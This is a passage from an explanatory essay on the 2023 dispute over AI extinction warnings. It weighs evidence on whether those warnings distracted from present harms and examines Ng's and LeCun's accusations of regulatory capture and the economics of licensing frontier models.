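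Lazar and colleagues went further than the distraction argument. They thought that worrying about rogue machines could make the more likely danger worse, because the executives had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". They warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once. But they thought most signatories believed the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, in which case harms already under way were more urgent. They still wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation, but not to dominate it.

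The distraction argument is weakest where it assumes that the danger was far off, because the case for dealing with extinction risk later gets weaker as AI improves. But the argument about who controls the technology does not depend on timing. A company with a monopoly on very capable AI would be a concern even if its models always followed instructions.

### Is "distraction" the right word?

Price objected that the editors behind the Nature editorial had forgotten a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might end the species. He argued that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure when leading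 scientists in the field disagreed. Price was hardly neutral, since he helped to found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, but the rule he cited is sound.

Calling the warnings a "distraction" also assumes that extinction did not deserve the attention. Moving some attention to it is sensible if it is a serious possibility, but any attention is wasted if the possibility is negligible. Most of the critics thought it was negligible or at least very remote. Whether attention should have gone to extinction cannot be determined from evidence about where attention went.

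Ending the talk of extinction would not automatically free people to work on bias, either. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as they could, dismissed the extinction warnings as "non-scientific" in a June essay, as Meyer reported. In the same essay, he urged readers to reject the "niche morality" he associated with concerns about bias and hate speech.

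An easier question is whether attention moved away from present harms at all. The answer could differ for readers' concern about those harms, public interest in them, funding for people who work on them, and legislation.

### What headlines did to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested readers' concern directly in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

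Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. One group of participants read five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, although not every experiment included all of these questions.

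The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with reading nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, some results were likely to look significant by chance, and the adjusted P values allow for this. Researchers usually call an effect significant if its P value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
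|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
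| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised fears of catastrophe, as expected, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted readers from present harms, the figures for those harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, including the only statistically significant one, which comes from the first study. If anything, reading about catastrophe seems to have made people slightly more willing to believe that AI could do ordinary damage too.

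The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which is larger than any of the rises and only just misses significance after adjustment. Critics of extinction talk could reasonably cite it if that were the only experiment, but the third study was bigger and its estimate was slightly positive. Its margin of error was about 0.3 either way, so the result is consistent with a small fall but not with one of 0.42. But the third study had no British participants, so it could not show whether the fall in the second study came from its British half.

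Present harms also worried people more than catastrophe did. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and thought those harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though one was human extinction. This may mean that people found the question hard to take literally.

The article's title is more definite than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they did not find consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Participants also saw only five headlines in one survey, which is little exposure compared with months of news. By 2024 the control group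 had already lived through a year of extinction stories, so the experiments measured the effect of seeing a few more.

A bigger limitation is that a participant can give ten out of ten to both catastrophe and bias, whereas Richards and colleagues were writing about limited resources, such as research time and space in a legislative programme. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the earlier studies to rank risks against each other, which would be a closer test, but their article focuses on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, still treats the question as contested because the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

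### Searches and followers

Late in 2023, a researcher who worked in AI governance tried to fill some of these gaps with public data. He found little sign of distraction, though he disclosed that his job put him closer to the people worried about extinction than to those working on present harms.

Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the extinction coverage of spring 2023, and searches for most of the well-known critics and their organisations held steady or rose. Because growing interest in AI as a whole could have hidden a distraction effect, the analysis also used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. The model covered 14 search topics from January 2022 onwards.

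For ten of the 14 topics, the estimated effect was not distinguishable from zero. Two of the other four estimates were positive. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much interest in a topic normally varies), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.

But searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.44), and searches for AI ethics fell by 0.1, with an interval that also excluded zero. The copyright result is the largest piece of evidence for distraction in the analysis, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and those searches rose substantially over the whole period.

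None of these estimates deserves much weight, in either direction. The model assumes that, apart from general interest in AI, nothing affects both searches about extinction and searches about the other topics. That is very unlikely. A lawsuit by novelists against an AI company might lead people to search for copyright in a week when few people were talking about extinction, and the model would count this as evidence that extinction talk reduces searches about copyright. The researcher himself said the model was not accurate and the evidence was weak.

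He also found that Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender abruptly gained Twitter followers around the time the extinction warnings were in the news. It makes sense that a public argument would make people on both sides better known. Vice, the BBC and others wanted somebody to disagree with the May statement, and these three did it well. But follower counts are a poor measure of attention to the harms themselves, because someone who follows Bender to see her mock the signatories has not necessarily learned anything about wrongful arrests.

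Much of the argument was about the press, but neither the search data nor the Zurich experiments measure which stories editors chose to run. When three British newspapers led their front pages with extinction by AI, the story displaced may have been an investigation into biased software, but it could equally have been a political row. Counts of risk topics in the news over several years are better evidence of whether extinction coverage displaced coverage of existing harms.

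### Money

Foundations that had funded work on AI's present harms continued to do so in 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with a 2021 grant of $1 million over three years. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but gave no timeframe.

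These figures rule out little beyond a sudden collapse in funding. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some decisions may have been well under way before the May statement. It is also impossible to know whether the groups would have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Nature's editors thought that fear of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment in AI companies, and spending on generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction talk caused the rise. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had both attracted investors and made people worry. They added that more investment in AI does not necessarily mean less work on its harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter. But their explanation fits the timing of OpenAI's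 deal with Microsoft, which came before the warnings.

In his Undark essay, Ryan Calo predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. He wrote that this would cost the companies "a pittance" compared with undoing AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. If he was right, extinction work was too cheap to take much money from anything else. The harm would come from letting companies avoid more expensive obligations, and evidence of that would be found in the law.

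### Legislation

Governments were working on present harms before the May statement and carried on afterwards. In April 2023, Context reported, American federal agencies announced that they would watch for bias in automated systems and for deceptive claims about AI. In May the European Union agreed a tougher draft of its AI Act, which required companies to share data and risk assessments for "high risk" uses. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference, workers' rights, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, though Congress passes few of the bills its members introduce.

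President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, is stronger evidence that extinction talk did not distract from existing harms. It was the main American AI policy of 2023, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most capable models. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

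The AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November, supports the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias or lost jobs, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle them better. An international meeting is a sensible place to discuss a danger that would affect every country. Still, few subjects get a summit, and the British government gave most of this one's discussion of risk to the more speculative dangers.

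Some British legislators agreed with the critics soon afterwards. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee's conclusion that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term dangers the committee listed included cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. It thought a catastrophe less likely but did not rule one out.

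Richards and colleagues based their case on the limited time of legislators and their staff. Lists of bills and summit sessions don't show how that time was spent, and neither the Zurich experiments nor the 2023 analysis of searches and grants measured it. It is also unsafe to guess, since senators at Altman's Senate hearing spent much of their time on more immediate concerns than extinction.

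## What did Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun accuse the lab leaders of in October 2023?

By the autumn of 2023 governments were drafting rules for AI, and critics of the extinction warnings were asking who would gain from them. Two famous AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, gave their answers in the last week of October. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, a research team that Google later merged with DeepMind, and had taught Sam Altman at Stanford. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook.

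Ng and LeCun accused different people of different things, and both said that some of those who feared extinction were sincere. But many reporters reduced the two men's complaints to a single accusation, that big technology companies were lying about extinction to get rid of competitors.

### Ng's Halloween letter

Ng spoke first, on 25 October, when his teaching company DeepLearning.AI sent subscribers a Halloween issue of its newsletter, The Batch (2023), about fears of AI. The introduction made fun of the March letter by proposing "a six-month pause in Earth's orbit around the sun". Ng's own letter, at the top of the issue, was serious. The web version has the headline *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*.

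Ng had spent the previous months asking people who worried about extinction how AI could cause it. They told him that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that an AI system might wipe people out inadvertently, as humans have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and kill everyone.

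That comparison is fair to anyone who offers nothing beyond "it could happen", but less fair to Stuart Russell, who in July had given ABC News a general argument about what happens when machines become more intelligent than people. Ng did not say whom he had asked, but his complaint about vagueness reasonably described what most newspaper readers had seen since May.

Ng cited high school students as evidence that the fear was doing harm. Some who took courses designed by Kira Learning had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction, and they did not want to be part of that. Ng did not say how many students felt this way. He disclosed that Kira Learning was a portfolio company of his investment firm, AI Fund.

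Ng was more careful about motives than the coverage suggests. He accepted that many of the worried people were sincere. He wrote that others had "a significant financial incentive to spread fear", and listed individuals who could earn speaking fees, nonprofits that could raise money "to combat the phantoms that they've conjured", and legislators who could attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies.

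Ng did not include AI companies in that list. A paragraph later, he wrote that lobbyists for large companies were trying to convince policymakers that AI was so dangerous that governments should require licences for large models. He added that some of those companies would prefer not to compete with open source. He did not name a company, a lobbyist or a bill. All of this could be true even if Altman, Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said in May.

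### LeCun's answer to Max Tegmark

Four days later Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, challenged LeCun on X. DailyAI reproduced both men's posts. Tegmark asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realising that the case for existential risk couldn't be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He credited that case to Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

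Tegmark's post explains much of LeCun's reply, but most reports quoted the reply without it. Tegmark had brought up corporate lobbying, presumably with Meta in mind, and had included the three chief executives in a list of authorities. LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He did not give an example of the lobbying.

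LeCun then accused Tegmark himself, along with Hinton and Bengio, of "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. He wrote that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which Tegmark himself would consider a catastrophe.

LeCun accused the executives of lobbying, and Tegmark and his allies of spreading fear. CNBC combined the two accusations in a report that survives as NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, in which the chief executives were also encouraging calls for a ban. That version implies a scheme in which executives frighten the public and then use that fear to lobby. In LeCun's post, scientists with nothing to sell do most of the frightening and executives take advantage of it, which requires no scheme. He made this explicit to Hinton on 31 October, writing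 that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business.

LeCun spent much of the post describing the alternative he favored. He expected AI systems to become the repository of all human knowledge and culture, so he wanted everyone to be able to contribute to them. Otherwise, he thought, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet". Tangermann reports in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* that LeCun also objected to talk of AI as "some natural phenomenon beyond our control", because identifiable people were building it and could choose to build it safely.

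LeCun had been saying for months that the fear was mistaken. In April he had called it "preposterously stupid" to think humanity would be doomed the minute somebody switched on a superintelligent system. In the autumn he told the Financial Times that intelligence had "nothing to do with a desire to dominate", and pointed out that Albert Einstein was neither rich nor powerful. The Einstein remark is a weak reply to people such as David Krueger, who had told the Associated Press in May that a system could threaten humanity without setting its own goals. But the dates suggest that LeCun did not invent his scepticism for lobbying purposes.

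### Did Ng say "lying"?

Ng visited Sydney in October and talked to the Australian Financial Review, which published the interview on 30 October. The aggregator Best of AI lists the interview under the newspaper's headline, *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023).

SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), which quotes Ng most fully, reports that he accused some large technology companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want open-source competitors. He said two bad ideas, that AI could make people go extinct and that governments should impose burdensome licensing requirements, had together produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI. He also said he favoured "thoughtful regulation". Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder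 says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) also quotes him as saying the fear had been "a weapon for lobbyists".

None of these sentences contains the word "lying". Somebody at the Financial Review most likely wrote it as a summary. Ng might have used the word elsewhere in the interview, but then the outlets that retold the story would have had good reason to quote it.

The summary was not outrageous. "Creating fear" to avoid competition is a serious charge, and harsher than the one Ng had made in his letter five days earlier. But lying means saying something you don't believe, and in his quoted remarks Ng discussed what the companies stood to gain, not what their leaders believed.

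Business Insider seems to have softened its headline after publication. Recruiting News Network's copy of the story, dated 30 October, is headlined *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are lying about the risks* (2023). Business Insider's Indian edition, posted at 12:01 a.m. local time on 1 November, has "inflating fears about" instead of "lying about". The first bullet point under the headline still has Ng saying that Big Tech "is lying about some AI risks", while the body of the story has the milder "stoking fears". Business Insider had asked Ng for comment outside his working hours and had not heard back when it published. It gave no reason for changing the headline, though the obvious reason is that the quotations didn't support the original wording.

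Other outlets repeated the word "lying". 80 Level, a site for video game developers, used it in the article's web address but wrote "exaggerated" in the text. VentureBeat put "lying" in quotation marks and attributed it to Ng, though the word came from a headline. VentureBeat also quoted Ng's "greatest fear", that exaggerated risks would help lobbyists get open-source models suppressed, and said the quotation came from an issue of The Batch published that day. The sentence is not in the Halloween letter, which was six days old by then.

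LeCun himself used the word "lying", then denied having done so. On 31 October he wrote that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was releasing its models openly "and not lying about AI existential risk", and added a smiling face. When critics objected, he told them that lying was "a big word that I haven't used". He was plainly joking in the original post, but it implied that every large technology company except Meta was lying.

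In the rest of that reply, LeCun wrote that some of the technology leaders were "genuinely worried", but he thought they were wrong and exaggerated. He also thought they had an "unwarranted superiority complex" that led them to believe that superhuman AI was just around the corner, and that they could be trusted to build it when "the populace" could not.

LeCun accused the lab leaders of arrogance and Ng accused them of commercial calculation, but the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. An executive who honestly believed that only a few careful companies should build advanced AI would ask for much the same rules as one who wanted to crush his competitors. Proof that a company lobbied for licences would therefore support both accusations equally well.

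### Names that Ng did not give

Ng refused to name anybody, so reporters suggested names themselves. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) said that he "didn't name names" and then suggested five: Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio. Hinton and Bengio are unlikely targets, since neither ran a company that would have faced open-source competition. In Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote that Ng had accused closed companies like OpenAI "(and presumably Google)". Newton was right to mark Google as a guess, but he should have marked OpenAI as one too, since Ng had not named either company.

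A worse mistake was to say that the lab leaders had signed the March letter calling for a six-month pause. An article for the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, cited a report by Business Insider's Hasan Chowdhury as saying that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed it. DailyAI made a similar claim about Altman and Hassabis. None of the three had signed the letter, but all had signed the May statement.

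The mistake mattered because a six-month halt on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have left OpenAI selling the most advanced model on the market, and nobody would have been allowed to overtake it. If Altman had asked for that, his request would be some of the better evidence for the capture argument. The Federalist Society's contributor believed he had, and went on to compare Biden's new executive order on AI to foxes making recommendations about henhouse design.

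### The replies

On 31 October, Hinton wrote that Ng was claiming the idea of extinction by AI was "a big-tech conspiracy". Hinton said this did not fit with the fact that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat".

This is a good answer to anyone who doubted Hinton, but Ng had accused companies and their lobbyists, and had written the week before that many worried people were sincere. A company can use an honest scientist's warning without his help or knowledge, as LeCun had more or less told Hinton.

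Explaining in May why he had left Google, Hinton said he could not talk freely about safety "as long as I'm paid by Google", Fortune (2023) reported. He evidently expected frank talk about danger to be awkward for the company. If Google had been trying to frighten the public, it would have welcomed such talk from its most famous scientist while he still worked there. But Hassabis signed the May statement while running Google's main AI laboratory, so Google was at least willing to tolerate this.

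That same month, Hinton and Bengio joined 22 other academics and experts in asking companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. This proposal is also hard to reconcile with a plot by the leading labs, because it would have been very expensive for the companies Ng suspected.

In another post Hinton suggested, sarcastically, that people should "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer". This was closer to the real disagreement, which was whether the most capable models are more like weapons or search engines. There is a case for restricting who can have them if they are like weapons, even if the restriction makes some companies rich, but not if they are like search engines. LeCun thought they were more like search engines. A collection of his posts on Hugging Face includes one from November about whether anybody had obtained a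 harmful ability from a language model that was not already described on the open web. He called this pretty much the most important question about short-term risk, and answered, "No clear evidence so far." That position was defensible in 2023, but it is much harder to defend for a model as good at breaking into software as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Hassabis replied to LeCun on CNBC, also on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he said, and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He divided the risks into present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by "bad actors", and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control. He argued that it was better to start discussing rules early than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

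Hassabis's denial is weak evidence on its own, and CNBC mentioned that DeepMind was closely advising the British government before the summit. The way he divided the risks is more revealing, because he described misuse as a question of "proliferation" and "access to these systems", which is the standard objection to open-source models and has nothing to do with extinction. A company that wanted to restrict its open-source rivals could have warned only about fraud and cyberattacks, which legislators would have found easier to believe in.

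Altman responded to Ng a few days after the interview, during a talk at Cambridge University. "I have respect for Andrew," he said. "But I respectfully disagree." In the exchange, reported in Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Sam Altman debacle reflects a wider debate over AI safety*, he gave the audience no reason for disagreeing.

Altman was more forthcoming on 16 November, the day before OpenAI's board fired him. Fortune (2023) reported that he did not want regulators to target startups or open-source models, or to give leaders like OpenAI the benefit of "regulatory capture". He said current technology did not need heavy regulation, but the world might want "collective global supervision" once a model could do the work of a whole company or country. He admitted that this message was hard to get across. It was consistent with the exemption for smaller developers that he and his colleagues had proposed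 in May.

Musk, who had his own AI company by then, commented that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars" and "not some startup in a garage". This might reassure startups, but it does not cover Meta, a giant company that trained large models and let other people download them.

Meredith Whittaker of Signal sided with the accusers. She called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that was "unmoored from scientific evidence", and said Big Tech was using it to promote its products and strengthen its position. She allowed, as LeCun did, that some believers might be sincere. Unlike him, she had no AI model to give away and no obvious stake in the competition between OpenAI and Meta.

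The four scientists at the centre of the quarrel, Ng, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, were old friends. Ng posted a photograph from a party celebrating Hinton's retirement from Google. LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio, and wrote that people could disagree about important things "but still be good friends". Their friendship may be why LeCun was so much gentler with Hinton than with the chief executives.

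### What the accusers stood to gain

LeCun worked for Meta, which had released its Llama models for others to download and modify. Strict rules for open models would have hurt the company. His joke about the one honest technology company also promoted Llama.

Meta's side was lobbying too. In early November LeCun announced that he had signed an open letter to President Biden arguing that AI regulation should promote open-source platforms, not hinder them. Executives from Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and Shopify also signed it, along with several prominent venture capitalists. Nick Clegg of Meta and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, made the same case in person at the British summit. None of this is improper, but LeCun is badly placed to treat lobbying as a sign of bad faith because he signed a letter to the president alongside his employer's executives.

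LeCun wrote in November that the dispute was "*not* 'Big Tech' versus The People or whatever", but open-source AI against closed AI. He was candid that Meta and IBM were on the open side with the startups. His account was more accurate than the headlines about Big Tech. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, disagreed with him at a conference in Paris that month, a week before the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman. By LeCun's account, Smith said that Llama was not really open because one person controlled Meta, and that OpenAI was trustworthy because a nonprofit owned it.

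Ng's interests were less direct. AI Fund invested in young companies, many of which would presumably find it cheaper to build on a free model than to pay OpenAI for access. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, told Newton that opinions about open source depended on a person's job. "If I were still in venture capital, I'd say the technology is democratizing," she said, and at the Defense Department she would have called it proliferating.

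But Ng's preferred rules would not have suited his investments in every respect. Both he and LeCun wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying models alone. LeCun wrote on 1 November that regulating products was fine, but he objected to regulating research and development, particularly with "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Two days earlier, Biden's executive order had set a threshold of that kind, with safety tests for models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any model then on the market had used. Regulating only uses would have spared Meta as a developer of models but affected companies that sell applications, including Kira Learning.

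LeCun, who has since left Meta, was still calling talk of extinction exaggerated and "extremely destructive" in May 2026, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that a small proportion of high school students were "actually kind of depressed" because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Ng made nearly the same complaint in 2023, and neither man offered figures for it.

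If leaving Google is evidence that Hinton was sincere, LeCun deserves similar credit for keeping his opinion after he left Meta. But LeCun still has a stake in the outcome. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) connects his speech at a United Nations conference on open source with his work on a project to train an advanced model that many countries could share and adapt.

### Ng's later versions

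Ng returned to the subject in mid-November 2023, while in San Francisco for World Economic Forum and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meetings. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023), he wrote that "some companies", along with some nonprofits and individuals, were exaggerating AI's risks, and that this gave legislators cover to pass rules that would hamper open source. "Exaggerating" is milder than "creating fear", and he again included nonprofits and individuals in the accusation.

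In the same letter, Ng wrote that few of the senior American officials he had talked to thought extinction was a realistic risk, and that the topic tended to produce "eye-rolls". They were worried about disinformation. A separate American faction wanted to restrict open-source models so that the country's adversaries could not use them for military or economic advantage. If that is right, it weakens his theory, because warnings of extinction would have been little use to a lobbyist in Washington, and the pressure on open source there came largely from other concerns. Ng thought that European officials took extinction more seriously, but France and Germany had just objected to the parts of the EU's AI Act that would have burdened developers of large models.

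In the next Halloween issue, on 30 October 2024, Ng wrote his most detailed account of motives, *The Psychology of AI Doom*. This time he began with AI companies, writing that those training large models had pushed governments to place "large regulatory burdens on competitors". He added a version of the marketing argument, that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed danger to interest investors, because a technology powerful enough to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". His most specific example involved a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, rather than a lab leader. It was an alleged conflict of interest, as Ng suggested the backer might profit from helping companies to comply.

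Ng also explained how somebody could become alarmist without planning to. He had seen people make mild statements about danger, receive attention and praise, and then grow more extreme, partly because they felt they had to stay consistent with what they had already said. This explanation is plausible, but it applies equally to people who began by playing the danger down.

Near the end of the letter he conceded that any specific person's motives were "hard to guess" and said he preferred to argue about what a policy would do. He still had not named a company or cited a document showing what its lobbyists had asked for.

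## Would licensing have favoured the leading companies, and did they lobby for it?

The capture argument is right only if licensing would have hurt the competitors of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic more than it hurt those three, and if the three lobbied for it. These are separate conditions, because a company can profit from a rule it didn't lobby for, or lobby for one that ends up costing it money.

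In 1971 the economist George Stigler described how established companies support strict rules, including licences, to keep new companies out of a market. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to this kind of regulatory capture, because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more about it than officials do. Officials who recognise this gap ask experts for help, and many of the experts work for the companies.

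At Altman's Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked him whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The exchange is a small example of how an agency could come to be staffed by people the leading company suggested, even if nobody was corrupt.

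### Who pays for a licence

Suppose a licence cost every company $5 million, an invented figure, in legal fees, safety tests and paperwork. A developer with a $1 billion budget would spend 0.5 per cent of it on the licence, while one with $10 million would spend half its budget before training anything. If enough small developers gave up, the large one could gain more from reduced competition than it spent on its own licence.

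The result changes if licences are required only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The developer with $10 million then pays nothing, while a developer just above the threshold adds about 5 per cent to its training bill. Only the leaders and the few companies rich enough to challenge them bear the cost, and it is hardly a barrier for those challengers. An economist told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

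What the threshold measures also matters. Money and computing power are easy to count, but as researchers find cheaper methods, dangerous models can fall below a threshold based on either. A threshold based on capability, such as whether a model could help somebody create a new biological agent, tracks the danger more closely, but it catches smaller companies as costs fall, so a rule that spares small developers at first may not do so for long. If the cost of building a model with that ability halved every year, a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million after three years, and the same $5 million licence would add 40 per cent to the bill.

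Apart from any fees, a startup might run out of money while it waited months for approval, and a large company would have staff who knew the officials. But delay would hurt the leaders too, and they would have the most to lose if an agency turned against them. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could take a licence away and put a company out of business, and Altman agreed that it should have that power.

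Other industries would also try to influence a licensing agency, alongside the leading AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, the healthcare industry, lawyers and media companies among the established groups whose income AI threatens. An agency could end up protecting lawyers from AI rather than OpenAI from startups. The paper argues against a central AI regulator, and evidence of incumbents seeking protection would have supported its case. Yet it describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for that kind of protection in recent decades. It adds that large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

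### What Altman told the senators

Altman asked for a licensing threshold. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him what a law should cover, he said it should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers working on a smaller scale. They might still have to follow some rules, but only systems above the threshold would need a licence "in a very intense way". He thought computing power would be the easiest way to set the threshold, but he preferred capability, which he considered more accurate though harder to define. His examples were a model that could manipulate people's beliefs and one that could help create new biological agents.

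Senator Peter Welch later asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said that one danger was a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not. He wanted the pressure to be "on us" and "on Google", though he warned that a smaller model could still do great harm. Gary Marcus, sitting beside Altman, said he fully agreed with Altman's answer and named regulatory capture as a further danger, in which rules achieve little except to "keep out the little players". The accusation that Ng and LeCun made in October had therefore already been raised in the Senate in May.

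Altman's Senate testimony is good evidence against the crudest version of the capture argument, that he asked for rules to crush startups, because he asked for close to the opposite. But a promise to spare competitors binds no one until it is written into law, and he did not define the threshold for needing a licence. He offered to send suggestions to both Ossoff and Kennedy, so OpenAI would have had a say in where that threshold was set.

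Another of Altman's answers fits the capture argument better. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the technology. Altman saw both benefits and dangers, and said one benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch at the leading edge. That is an advantage for a regulator, but also a convenient argument for a company that expects to be one of the few. He added that there had to be enough providers for consumers to have a choice.

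How much regulation Sam Altman wanted is less clear than his reputation suggests. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him proposing a combination of "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is much lighter, because a company only has to tell the government about its model. He was firmer with Senators Graham and Kennedy, asking for a new agency that would issue licences. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for much more powerful systems that might come later, not existing models, so OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4 without one.

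The senators had suspicions of their own, independent of Ng. Josh Hawley said that federal agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal worried about rules that help "the big guys to get bigger". He had also heard many industries say they favoured rules, "but not those rules", although he thought the witnesses were sincere.

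### Licensing a model that anyone can copy

Altman's exemption for open-source projects covered only the less capable ones. It would have protected a volunteer or a university laboratory, but not Meta, which could easily afford a licence and wanted to give away large models.

Openly released models are difficult to license because a licence usually depends on what its holder does afterwards. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a fault or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can do none of this, and the copies would still work if an agency revoked the licence. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) explains that open release can put a dangerous tool beyond any company's ability to "monitor, restrict or recall" it.

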